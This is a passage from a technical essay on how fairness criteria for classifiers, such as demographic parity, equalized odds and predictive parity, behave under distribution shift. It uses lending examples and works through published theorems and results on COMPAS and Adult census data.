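*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fixed model's disparity cannot change if each group's distribution of features and labels stays the same. The paper defines disparity as the sum, over pairs of groups, of a function that compares the two groups' distributions of features, labels and predictions. The result holds for any such function that is never negative and equals zero when the distributions match.

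Averages across groups do change. The lender's overall risk rises, as in the earlier calculation under loss equality, and its overall approval rate falls from 69% to 63.75%. If the lender had satisfied demographic parity, the overall approval rate would not have changed.

Some fairness measures include such an average. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports violations of equalized odds as the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. Applied to the lender's approval rates, this method gives a violation of 14 points before the shift (55% against 69%) and 8.75 points after it. The lender appears fairer after the shift only because the overall rate has moved towards the smaller group's. Chen and colleagues exclude such measures by assuming that group size does not affect disparity.

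Small samples cause a separate estimation problem. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) enumerated all 553,270,671 ways in which 56 people in two groups could divide into correct and incorrect predictions for each label. When one group was very small, comparisons of true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values were mostly undefined, because a group with no repayers, for example, has no true positive rate. Comparisons of approval rates and accuracy were undefined only when a group was missing altogether. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of 56 exaggerates the problem, but a lender whose smaller group shrinks to a few applicants may be unable to verify a fairness property that the model still has.

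### A change in some other attribute

Now let the lender judge fairness by race while the share of men among its applicants changes. Race and sex are independent, so each race has the same share of men. The model approves applicants at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Whole race, at 50% men | Whole race, at 80% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race a | 40% | 20% | 30% | 36% |
| Race b | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

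The gap between the races grows from 0 to 0.06, although the model treats every combination of race and sex as before and the distribution-equality assumption holds throughout. Risk parity failed in the same way when applicants moved from the countryside to the towns.

If $q$ is the share of men, the gap is

$$q(0.4-0.3)+(1-q)(0.2-0.3)=0.2q-0.1,$$

which is zero only at $q=0.5$. The model favours race a among men and race b among women, and at an even split the two differences cancel. A straight line that is zero at two different points is zero everywhere. So, when race and sex are independent, demographic parity can hold at two different shares of men only if the model approves men of both races at one rate and women of both races at one rate.

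Equalized odds can also fail when the mix of men and women changes. Suppose that prevalence is the same in all four combinations of race and sex. Among applicants who would repay, the model approves 90% of men and 70% of women in race a, and 80% of both in race b. If half the applicants in each race are men, the true positive rate is 80% for both races. If 80% are men, it is 86% for race a and 80% for race b. Each rate is an average over men and women, weighted by their shares among applicants who would repay. If prevalence differs by sex, these shares differ from those among all applicants, so the weights depend on the fairness criterion. Giguere and colleagues therefore derive the importance weights in their fairness tests separately for each conditioning event. Predictive parity can fail in the same way, with weights that depend on who is approved.

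### A change in prevalence within groups

The next case is group-conditional prior probability shift, in which each group's prevalence can change but $P(X\mid Y,A)$ stays fixed.

Equalized odds survives it, and the proof is short. In group $a$, the model approves applicants whose features fall in some set $B_a$. For either label $y$,

$$P_t(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,Y=y)=P_t(X\in B_a\mid A=a,Y=y)=P_s(X\in B_a\mid A=a,Y=y)=P_s(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,Y=y).$$

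Each group keeps both of its error rates, so equalized odds holds on the target if and only if it held on the source. Singh and colleagues stated the condition in 2019, and Chen and colleagues noted the result for label shift in 2022. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (February 2026), Asiaee and Aryan also worked out what happens to the other criteria.

Write $\pi_a$ for the prevalence in group $a$. Approved applicants are either repayers or defaulters, so the group's approval rate is

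$$\text{AR}_a=\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a=\text{FPR}_a+\pi_a(\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a).$$

The error rates are constant, so the approval rate is a straight line in prevalence with slope $\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a$. The first term, $\pi_a\text{TPR}_a$, counts the approved repayers, and dividing it by the approval rate gives the PPV:

$$\text{PPV}_a=\frac{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a}{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a}.$$

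A model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups satisfies all the criteria when prevalence is 0.3 in both. If prevalence then rises to 0.5 in one group, that group's approval rate rises from 0.38 to 0.50 and its PPV from 0.63 to 0.80. Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity and predictive parity fail. Risk parity also holds, because the model makes errors on 20% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, so their proportions don't affect its risk. When these error rates differ, risk changes with prevalence. The lender's model, for example, errs on 10% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, so its risk falls as prevalence rises.

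A shift of this kind can also create parity. If the repayment rate in the lender's smaller group rose from 50% to 75%, its approval rate would rise from 55% to 72.5%. Its PPV would also rise, and both measures would match the larger group's.

PPV changes nonlinearly with prevalence and can be very sensitive to it when positives are rare. With the same TPR and FPR, a rise in prevalence from 1% to 3% increases the approval rate by 1.2 points and PPV by about 7 points.

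Chen and colleagues turn the slope into a bound. For two groups,

$$\text{gap}_t\le \text{gap}_s+\sum_a|\pi_{t,a}-\pi_{s,a}|\cdot|\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a|,$$

where the gap is the difference in approval rates. In the example above the bound is $0.2\times0.6=0.12$, exactly the gap that appeared. They see in this a trade-off between accuracy and the transfer of fairness, because a model that separates repayers from defaulters well has a steep slope. The bound ignores direction, however. If prevalence rose by 0.2 in both groups, it would allow a gap of 0.24 when the true gap was zero. Chen and colleagues also tried it on US census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they applied models from 2014 to the same state's 2018 data, the bound overestimated the change in the gap between men and women, but had the right order of magnitude.

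An error in the COMPAS data shows the same pattern with a real score. ProPublica's file on reoffending within two years rightly left out people screened after 1 April 2014 who had not reoffended, since their two years were not yet up. But it kept 998 people screened after that date who had. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, compared the file with and without them:

| | Prevalence | False positive rate | PPV |
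|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, without the 998 | 43% | 44.8% | 55% |
| Black defendants, with them | 51% | 44.8% | 63% |
| White defendants, without the 998 | 30% | 23.5% | 49% |
| White defendants, with them | 39% | 23.5% | 59% |

The false positive rates had to match, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and all 998 did. The overall false negative rate could have changed but hardly did, since 62% of the extra reoffenders had a high score, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders. Chouldechova's analysis uses the inflated prevalences, 51% and 39%, but her argument requires only that prevalence differ between the groups, and the corrected figures still differ by 13 points.

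The error distorts a study of prevalence shift more. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2020) uses COMPAS as a real example. In its data, the share of reoffenders rose between 2013 and 2014 from 48.6% to 70.6% among black defendants and from 32.7% to 63.6% among white defendants. Its 6,087 records are close in number to the 6,150 black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file, where everyone screened after 1 April 2014 is a reoffender. Much of the apparent shift is therefore probably an artefact.

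### When demographic parity survives

Suppose that a model satisfies demographic parity at prevalences $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, and again at $\pi'_0$ and $\pi'_1$. With $\Delta_a=\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a$, this means

$$\text{FPR}_0+\pi_0\Delta_0=\text{FPR}_1+\pi_1\Delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{FPR}_0+\pi'_0\Delta_0=\text{FPR}_1+\pi'_1\Delta_1.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

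$$(\pi'_0-\pi_0)\Delta_0=(\pi'_1-\pi_1)\Delta_1.$$

From this, *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* derives what it calls an impossibility theorem. If prevalence has changed in at least one group, either the model is uninformative in both groups ($\text{TPR}_a=\text{FPR}_a$), or the changes in prevalence are inversely proportional to the slopes, so group 0's change divided by group 1's equals $\Delta_1/\Delta_0$.

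The product form above is safer than this ratio, which is undefined when prevalence changes only in group 0. In that case parity holds only if $\Delta_0$ is zero, so any model that can tell repayers from defaulters in that group loses exact parity. When prevalence changes in both groups, parity holds if the two effects are equal. If the model also satisfies equalized odds, the slopes are equal, so prevalence must change by the same number of percentage points in each group.

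A remark in the same paper gives a different condition, that prevalence changes by the same ratio in both groups. A small example shows that this condition does not agree with the theorem.

| | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | Approval rate | Approval rate after prevalence rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 90% | 25% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Group 1 | 40% | 80% | 10% | 38% | 52% |

Prevalence grew by the same ratio in both groups, but their approval rates now differ by 7.5 points. Under the theorem, parity is preserved only if the increases in prevalence in groups 0 and 1 are in the proportion 0.70 to 0.65. For example, raising prevalence by 14 points in group 0 and 13 points in group 1 keeps the approval rates equal, at 47.1%. If the groups start at parity, increasing prevalence by the same ratio in both preserves it only when they have the same false positive rate.

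Predictive parity has an exact condition too, which is easiest to see by writing Chouldechova's identity in odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}_a}{1-\text{PPV}_a}=\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}_a}{\text{FPR}_a}.$$

The last factor is constant, so predictive parity continues to hold only if the odds of repayment change by the same factor in both groups. Equal values of $\text{TPR}_a/\text{FPR}_a$ do not guarantee parity, although Asiaee and Aryan's theorem for this criterion lists them as a special case. In the example with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, both groups had a ratio of 4, but their PPVs ended up at 0.63 and 0.80.

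Biswas and Mukherjee favour another criterion for such shifts, proportional equality, which requires the ratio between the groups' approval rates to match the ratio between their prevalences. A fixed model can fail this criterion too. In the same example, both ratios start at 1, but after the shift the ratio is 1.32 for approval rates and 1.67 for prevalences. Biswas and Mukherjee therefore change the model, choosing for each group a classifier suited to its estimated prevalence.

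### Restoring parity without new labels

Because the error rates carry over, a lender can estimate the new prevalence before any new applicant has repaid or defaulted. It knows the TPR and FPR from the source and can observe the approval rate on the target. Rearranging the formula for the approval rate gives

$$\pi_a=\frac{\text{AR}_a-\text{FPR}_a}{\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a}.$$

An approval rate of 0.50 in the running example gives $(0.50-0.20)/0.60=0.5$, the correct prevalence.

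TAP-GPPS, the correction method in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, starts by estimating the prevalence in each group. It can do this by inverting the source error rates or by using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between correcting the scores for a guessed prevalence and averaging the corrected scores to improve the guess.

Next, the method corrects each applicant's predicted probability of repayment by multiplying its odds by the factor by which the group's prevalence odds changed. If prevalence rises from 0.3 to 0.5, its odds rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3. A predicted probability of 0.4 has odds of 2:3, which become 14:9, a probability of about 0.61.

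Finally, TAP-GPPS tries a range of approval rates. For each one, it finds the threshold in each group that would approve that share of the group's target applicants, and it keeps the rate with the lowest estimated risk. That estimate needs no target labels either:

$$\sum_a P_t(A=a)\big[\pi_{t,a}(1-\text{TPR}_a)+(1-\pi_{t,a})\text{FPR}_a\big].$$

The error rates here are those at the new thresholds, which the lender can measure on source data.

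Asiaee and Aryan first tested the theory on synthetic data with two groups and two features. They varied the prevalences but kept $P(X\mid Y,A)$ fixed, so the test could check the formulas but not whether real populations shift this way. The equalized-odds gap (the difference in TPR plus the difference in FPR) stayed near 0.03 throughout. The demographic-parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2 and stayed close to the predicted line.

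They then applied the correction to a shift in which the two groups swapped prevalences, from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3:

| Method | Accuracy | Approval-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| Equal approval rates, uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS with expectation-maximisation | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
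| Thresholds tuned with target labels | 81.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

Correcting the scores made almost no difference to parity because the correction never changes the order of applicants within a group. Approving the top 40% of each group selects the same people with or without it. The correction affects only the choice of the common approval rate. The new thresholds closed most of the approval-rate gap, but they increased the equalized-odds gap about fivefold and widened the PPV gap.

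Asiaee and Aryan found similar results for parity between the sexes in the Adult census data, again after creating the shift by resampling. With target prevalences of 15% and 40%, the correction reduced the approval-rate gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. With prevalences of 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004 and accuracy from 85.5% to 85.0%. Most of that 0.149 gap came from unequal error rates, because if the sexes had had equal error rates, a five-point difference in prevalence could have produced a gap of at most 0.05. With prevalences of 8% and 45%, the gap fell from 0.216 to 0.006, and the final accuracy was 80.6%.

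In the synthetic tests, about 500 unlabelled target applicants per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05. The method also needs each applicant's protected group at the time of the decision, because the thresholds differ by group.

### Other shifts

Singh and colleagues state two conditions on the features $X$ that a model uses, and these cover label shift, covariate shift and the other kinds of shift. A model's demographic-parity gap stays the same if $P(X\mid A)$ is the same on source and target, and its equalized-odds gap stays the same if $P(X\mid Y,A)$ is the same on both. Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, since changes in the two groups can cancel. They point out that only the first condition can be tested without target labels.

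The first condition makes demographic parity robust to concept shift, in which the same files arrive from each group but repayment behaviour changes. The model's decisions depend only on the files, so it approves the same people however many of them now default. Its error rates and PPVs can change by different amounts in each group, so equalized odds and predictive parity can fail.

Covariate shift can break all the criteria. It keeps the repayment rate for any given file but changes how common each file is. If the model approves some files with a repayment rate of 95% and others with 75%, a group in which the second kind becomes more common will have a lower PPV. For approval rates, Chen and colleagues give a bound. Let $\omega_a(x)$ be the frequency of file $x$ in group $a$ on the target divided by its frequency on the source. The change in the group's approval rate is the covariance, on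 the source, between $\omega_a$ and the model's decision, so

$$|\text{AR}_{t,a}-\text{AR}_{s,a}|\le\sqrt{\text{AR}_{s,a}(1-\text{AR}_{s,a})\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\omega_a)}.$$

The bound allows the largest change for a group with an approval rate of 50%. If $\omega_a$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, that group's rate can change by up to ten percentage points.

Real shifts may satisfy none of these conditions. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs of American patients and applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. Using statistical tests, they found that the two datasets differed in age mix, in how common several conditions were among people of the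 same age and sex, and in the images of people with the same condition, age and sex. For example, the Colombian cases often had more photographs.

The table below lists which criteria are certain to carry over for a fixed model if they hold on the source. Overall accuracy can change under any of these shifts. Under loss equality, only risk parity is certain to carry over, because approvals and error rates can change while each group's risk stays the same, as in the savings example.

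| Shift | What stays fixed | Risk parity | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift, $T=A$ | $P(X,Y\mid A)$ | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Can change |
| Demographic shift, $T\neq A$ | $P(X,Y,A\mid T)$ | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Subpopulation shift | Each group's risk, for every candidate model | Kept | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
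| Group-conditional prior probability shift | $P(X\mid Y,A)$ | Can change | Can change | Kept | Can change | Can change |
| Covariate shift | $P(Y\mid X,A)$ | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Concept shift | $P(X,A)$ | Can change | Kept | Can change | Can change | Kept |

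## When does enforcing fairness in training improve accuracy on the target population?

A lender that expects its applicants to change can train a new model with a fairness constraint, so that training considers only models that treat the groups equally by some chosen measure. On the source, the best model that satisfies the constraint never has lower risk than the best model overall. But the constraint can reduce risk on the target, because the unconstrained model suits the source's group mix and may not suit the target's. Maity and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their paper was first titled *There Is No Trade-Off*, but the later, retitled version includes a theorem on when the constraint does harm.

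### Models as points on a plane

With two groups, each candidate model's risk profile is a point on a plane, with the majority's risk $R_1$ on one axis and the minority's risk $R_0$ on the other. These points form the risk set $\mathcal{R}$. A model's overall risk is the average of its two coordinates, weighted by each group's share of the population.

Models with the same overall risk lie on a straight line, and the group mix sets the line's slope. Unconstrained training picks the point of the risk set on the lowest such line. If the majority makes up 80% of the source, a one-point drop in majority risk offsets a rise of up to four points in minority risk. With an even mix, it offsets a rise of only one point. A change in the group mix therefore changes the slope, and a different model can become the best.

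Under loss equality, each candidate model's risk on a given group is the same in the source and the target. The points therefore stay where they are while the lines of equal overall risk tilt with the change in group proportions. Without loss equality, the target would have its own risk set, and we could not tell from the source data where any model lies in it.

Models that satisfy risk parity lie on the diagonal $R_1=R_0$, so training with a risk-parity constraint searches only the part of the risk set on that diagonal.

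In this picture, a change in the group mix would do no damage if the lender could fit a separate classifier to each group with unlimited data. The lender would minimise each coordinate independently, so the same pair of classifiers would be best for every mix and a constraint could not improve on it. Under loss equality, the mix matters because the groups share a model that cannot serve both perfectly, or because there is too little data from the smaller group.

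### When the constraint helps and when it harms

Suppose the majority makes up 80% of the source. The unconstrained model has a risk of 10% on the majority and 30% on the minority, and the best model with equal risks has 18% on both. On the source, the unconstrained model has a lower overall risk, 14% compared with 18%.

Write $w$ for the majority's share of the target, $\tilde R_1$ and $\tilde R_0$ for the unconstrained model's two risks, and $R_F$ for the fair model's common risk. All three risks come from the source, and loss equality allows the lender to use them on the target. The fair model has a target risk of $wR_F+(1-w)R_F=R_F$, whatever $w$ is. It is better than the unconstrained model when

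$$w\tilde R_1+(1-w)\tilde R_0 > R_F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w < \frac{\tilde R_0-R_F}{\tilde R_0-\tilde R_1}.$$

This result is Maity and colleagues' Theorem 3.2. In the example, the threshold is a majority share of $(0.30-0.18)/(0.30-0.10)=0.6$. The constraint lowers the risk from 20% to 18% if the target is half majority and half minority, but raises it from 16% to 18% if the majority still makes up 70%.

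The division preserves the inequality only if the unconstrained model performs worse on the minority. If it performs worse on the majority, the inequality reverses. The theorem's closing sentence calls the constraint demographic parity, but the proof requires the fair model to have equal group risks, so the result is about risk parity. Demographic parity equalizes approval rates, which would not make the fair model's risk independent of $w$.

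The threshold can never be above the majority's share of the source, because the unconstrained model is at least as accurate as the fair one there. It is usually below that share, and the majority's share has to fall by more than the difference before the constraint improves accuracy on the target. In the example, the difference is 20 points.

Sometimes no shift is large enough for the fairness constraint to improve accuracy. If no candidate model can bring the minority's risk below 30%, the fair model has to raise the majority's risk to 30%, and the threshold is zero. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, describes the same situation, in which accuracy cannot rise for the worst-off group and the only way to make the model fair is to lower it for the others. The lender's original model could be such a case. If its risks of 12.5% and 15% are the lowest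 possible for the two groups, risk parity means a risk of 15% for both.

### When the constraint finds the best target model

Theorem 3.2 compares two models, but a third may be better than both. Maity and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 concerns the more ambitious goal of finding the best possible model for the target by training on the source with a constraint. It covers any number of groups and the conditional version of loss equality, in which a risk profile has one entry for each combination of $A$ and the discriminative attribute $V$.

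The theorem makes three assumptions. The first is that loss equality holds for these combinations. The second is that the risk set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points. Convexity is easy to arrange, because a lender that chooses between two models at random for each applicant gets a weighted average of their risk profiles. The third is that the best model for the target population already satisfies the fairness constraint.

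Let $p_s$ and $p_t$ be the lists of weights $P_s(A,V)$ and $P_t(A,V)$, let $R^*$ be the risk profile of the best target model, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all fair profiles. Under the three assumptions, constrained training on the source finds $R^*$ if and only if

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{F}}(p_t-p_s)-p_t \in \mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(R^*)+\mathcal{F}^{\perp}.$$

The bias in the training data is the difference $p_s-p_t$. It is the sum of a part in $\mathcal{F}^{\perp}$, which is perpendicular to every fair profile, and a part in $\mathcal{F}$, given by the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{F}}$. The perpendicular part adds nothing to the overall risk of any fair model, because its inner product with a fair profile is zero. When training is constrained to fair models, this part therefore cannot affect which model is chosen, however large it is. The part in $\mathcal{F}$ changes the risks of fair models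 and may change their ranking.

The remaining symbol, $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(R^*)$, is the normal cone of the risk set at $R^*$. Apart from a minus sign, it is the set of weights for which $R^*$ has the lowest weighted risk among all candidates. The cone is wide at a sharp corner of the risk set, so $R^*$ stays the best under many weights, but it is a single direction on a smooth stretch of the boundary. The whole condition can be rearranged to $-p_s\in\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(R^*)+\mathcal{F}^{\perp}$, which is the standard way to state that no fair model has lower risk than $R^*$ on the source. The longer form adds the split, which shows how much of the bias is harmless.

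Corollary 4.4 covers the case in which all of it is harmless: if $p_s-p_t$ lies in $\mathcal{F}^{\perp}$, constrained training finds $R^*$. For risk parity, this is always true. A fair profile has the same risk $c$ for every group, so its overall risk is

$$\sum_a P(A=a)\,c = c,$$

because the group weights add up to one. Source and target therefore rank the fair models identically. The best fair model on the source is the best fair model on the target, and if the best target model is fair, it must be the same one. This argument uses loss equality twice, to ensure that a model which is fair on the source is fair on the target, and to keep $c$ the same. It does not even need the risk set to be convex.

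With $V=Y$, a fair profile has one risk $u_y$ for each label, the same in every group, and its overall risk is

$$\sum_{a,y}P(A=a,Y=y)\,u_y=\sum_y P(Y=y)\,u_y.$$

The corollary again does not depend on the group weights, but it does depend on the label proportions. It allows any change in who the repayers and defaulters are, provided that repayers make up the same share of the source and the target. For any other $V$, the proportions of $V$ must match instead. Maity and colleagues suggest using the department as $V$ for Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap arose largely because women applied to more competitive departments. The corollary would require each department to receive the same share of applications in the source and the target.

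Maity and colleagues' main example of bias, missing positive cases from a disadvantaged group, does not meet this requirement because it lowers the share of positives. The corollary alone does not cover it, so recovery depends on whether the remaining bias is small enough. In the example of the lender's archive of incomplete records, the lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of repayers and wrongly approves 20% of defaulters in both groups, so it is fair in the conditional sense. Suppose it is the best model for the target, and the only other fair model wrongly refuses 12% of repayers and wrongly approves 15.8% of defaulters. On the target, where 70% repay, their risks are 13% and 13.14%. The second model has the lower risk if repayers make up less than 67.7% of the records. If the archive is missing half of the smaller group's 100 repayers, the share is 68.4%, and constrained training still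 finds the lender's model. If it is missing more than 70 of them, training selects the second model.

### Why the two theorems agree

Corollary 4.4 states that enforcing risk parity finds the best target model from any source mix, while Theorem 3.2 states that it can raise target risk. Both can hold because only Corollary 4.4 assumes that the best target model is fair. We can see the difference by adding a third candidate to the earlier example, with a risk of 13% on the majority and 21% on the minority.

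| Majority's share of target | Unconstrained model (10%, 30%) | Third model (13%, 21%) | Fair model (18%, 18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | **14.0%** | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| 70% | 16.0% | **15.4%** | 18.0% |
| 50% | 20.0% | **17.0%** | 18.0% |
| 30% | 24.0% | 18.6% | **18.0%** |

The fair model beats the unconstrained one whenever the majority's share is below 60%, as Theorem 3.2 predicts. It is the best of the three only when that share is below 37.5%, and only there does the assumption behind Theorem 4.3 hold. At an even mix, the constraint improves accuracy without finding the best model. (A lender that knew the target mix could also reweight its training data to match, and would then find the third model.)

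Theorem 4.3 therefore holds for any source mix, but not for every target mix. The fair model is best over a range of target mixes here because the risk set has a corner on the diagonal. If the boundary were smooth there, the fair model would be best at exactly one target mix.

### What the experiments test

Maity and colleagues tested the conditional version, with equalized odds as the constraint. They used an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that fits a series of reweighted logistic regressions and combines them into a randomised classifier. As a baseline, they ran the same algorithm with a tolerance too loose to impose any constraint, so both runs had the same candidate models.

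In their simulation, each of the four combinations of group and label makes up 25% of the target population. Each label makes up 50% of the source data, and the under-represented group supplies between 1 and 25 of those 50 percentage points. Half of each group is positive in both populations, and people with the same group and label have features drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. Loss equality therefore holds by design, and the label proportions match, as the corollary requires.

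Over 100 runs, the constrained model's accuracy on the target stayed almost constant as the source became more unbalanced, and it was consistently higher than the baseline's. With the under-represented group at 1% per label, the baseline misclassified every negative-label member of that group, and its accuracy fell to about 75%. It did slightly worse at 5%, where the few minority examples acted as outliers and distorted its boundary for the other group too. On test data resembling the source, the baseline could outperform the constrained model when the under-represented group's share was 10% or less.

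The tests on real records followed the same plan. For COMPAS, the task was to predict reoffending, with four groups defined by sex and race (white or non-white). In each of 100 runs, the researchers trained on 70% of the records and tested on the rest. They tested first on all the remaining records, then on a subsample in which the four groups were equally large and the share of reoffenders was unchanged. They repeated the procedure on the Adult census data.

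| Data | Test population | With constraint | Without constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rebalanced target | 65.2% | 63.4% |
| COMPAS | Like the source | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| Adult | Rebalanced target | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Adult | Like the source | 84.3% | 84.7% |

The fairness constraint improved accuracy on both rebalanced targets and reduced it on both source-like test sets, as the theory predicts. The gains are modest. On COMPAS, the average gain was 1.8 percentage points, while accuracy varied by about one point between runs.

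These results cannot show whether loss equality holds when a real population changes, because the target data came from the same records as the training data. Random subsampling within each combination of group and label doesn't change any model's expected risk for that combination, so the assumption held by construction. The rebalanced data also kept any bias in the labels. Maity and colleagues motivate their work partly by the effect of racism on arrest and conviction rates, but a defendant whom the police arrested unjustly still counts as a reoffender in the rebalanced data.

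The tests left open whether the best model for the rebalanced population would be fair, and whether the constraint would hold on new data. The constraint seems to have held only roughly. A model with exactly equal error rates in all groups would be equally accurate on the rebalanced and source-like test sets, because the two sets have the same label proportions. The constrained model lost 0.8 points of accuracy on COMPAS and gained 0.9 on Adult.

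### Missing and mislabelled repayers

Blum and Stangl (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Recovering from Biased Data*, but they assumed that a specific process corrupts a disadvantaged group's data. Unlike loss equality, their assumption allows the labels to be wrong.

In their model, each group has its own best classifier. Both classifiers approve the same share of their group and make errors at the same rate $\eta$, spread evenly over everyone. In lending terms, each applicant the best classifier would approve has the same chance $\eta$ of defaulting, and each it would refuse has the same chance of repaying. The groups therefore have equal prevalence. The source data for the disadvantaged group include each positive case with probability $\beta_+$ and each negative case with probability $\beta_-$, and each included positive is recorded as a negative with probability $\nu$. The advantaged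 group's data are accurate.

Suppose the best classifiers would approve 900 people from the larger group and 300 from the smaller, and that a third of those approved in each group would default. The archive is missing 60% of the smaller group's repayers, so of those 300 people it contains 80 repayers and 100 defaulters instead of 200 and 100. Refusing all of them makes 20 fewer errors in the archive than approving them, so unconstrained training will produce a classifier that refuses them. On the target population, the refusals cause 100 extra errors.

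Equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, prevents this. If the lender refuses everyone in the smaller group, it must also refuse everyone in the larger group. Refusing the larger group turns away 600 repayers to avoid 300 defaulters, which adds 300 errors on the archive, while refusing the smaller group removes only 20. Refusing only some of the 300 people in the smaller group does not help, because the lender would then have to refuse the same proportion of the 900 in the larger group.

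Blum and Stangl's Theorem 4.1 generalises this calculation. If $r$ is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, training with the equality-of-opportunity constraint finds the best classifier when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big((1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_-\big)>0$$

and

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big((1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big)>0.$$

The first inequality ensures that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the corrupted data than one that refuses everyone, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than one that approves everyone. In the example, the left side of the first inequality is $280/1200$, or about 0.23. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below a third, both hold for any amount of missing data and any rate of mislabelling short of 100%.

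The choice of constraint matters more here than in Maity and colleagues' framework. Equality of opportunity works when records are mislabelled because the recorded repayers are still a random sample of the real ones, so each model's true positive rate is unchanged. Equalized odds works when records are missing but fails when they are mislabelled, because mislabelling inflates the measured false positive rate, so the constraint excludes the best classifier.

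Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity for both kinds of bias, and for missing records they are right. If half of each group repays and the source has lost half of the disadvantaged group's repayers, a perfect classifier approves a third of the disadvantaged group in the source and half of the other group, which violates demographic parity. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for missing data that hurt one group and not the other. Even the model that is correct for a population with equal repayment rates will usually approve the two groups at different rates on the biased data.

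For mislabelling, however, the rejection seems mistaken. Mislabelling changes nobody's features, so the best classifier approves the same share of each group in the source as in the target, and demographic parity does not exclude that classifier. With a perfect classifier and no missing records, refusing all the repayers in both groups increases the errors in the source if $2r\nu<1$, which always holds when the disadvantaged group is a minority.

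That inequality also follows from a theorem in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* by Sharma and Deshpande (2023), which gives conditions for demographic parity to recover the best classifier. But those conditions cover the case of the missing repayers above, where the best classifier violates parity on the source. The theorem can hold in that case only if parity refers to approval rates in the original population, which a lender with a damaged archive cannot measure.

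### How the two theories compare

The two theories overlap when records are missing at random within each combination of group and label. Loss equality then holds with $V=Y$, and Blum and Stangl's inequalities give one answer to how small the leftover bias in Theorem 4.3 has to be. Maity and colleagues' theory also covers any task that minimises a risk, not only yes-or-no decisions, while Blum and Stangl's also covers wrong labels. Maity and colleagues describe Blum and Stangl's conditions as sufficient but not necessary. This understates the result, because Blum and Stangl had already noted that their theorem is tight, and Sharma and Deshpande proved that the conditions are necessary and sufficient in the same setting.

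Sharma and Deshpande's method also explains why recovery is possible. The bias changes applicants' apparent chances of repaying but does not change their order within a group. The best constrained classifier approves everyone above some threshold in each group, so the bias can only move the thresholds. In Blum and Stangl's model, every applicant's true chance of repaying is either $\eta$ or $1-\eta$, so a threshold can move anywhere between these two values without changing any decisions.

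Real applicants can have any chance of repaying, including values between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. To cover arbitrary data, Sharma and Deshpande let the target classifier abstain on applicants in that range, and they prove that constrained training makes the right decision for everyone else. They also have a version for arbitrary sets of candidate models, but it requires $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ to be nearly equal, within 5% of each other in the case they illustrate. This allows an archive to lose most of the disadvantaged group's records, but only if it loses repayers and defaulters at almost the same rate. The version therefore doesn't cover the severe loss of repayers that made Blum and Stangl's result striking.

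All of these theorems also assume unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated Blum and Stangl's process with missing positives, a 20% minority and $\eta=0.4$. They trained a seven-parameter logistic regression under equalized odds and measured how often it agreed with the best classifier on unbiased test data.

| Training examples | Average agreement with the best classifier |
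|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

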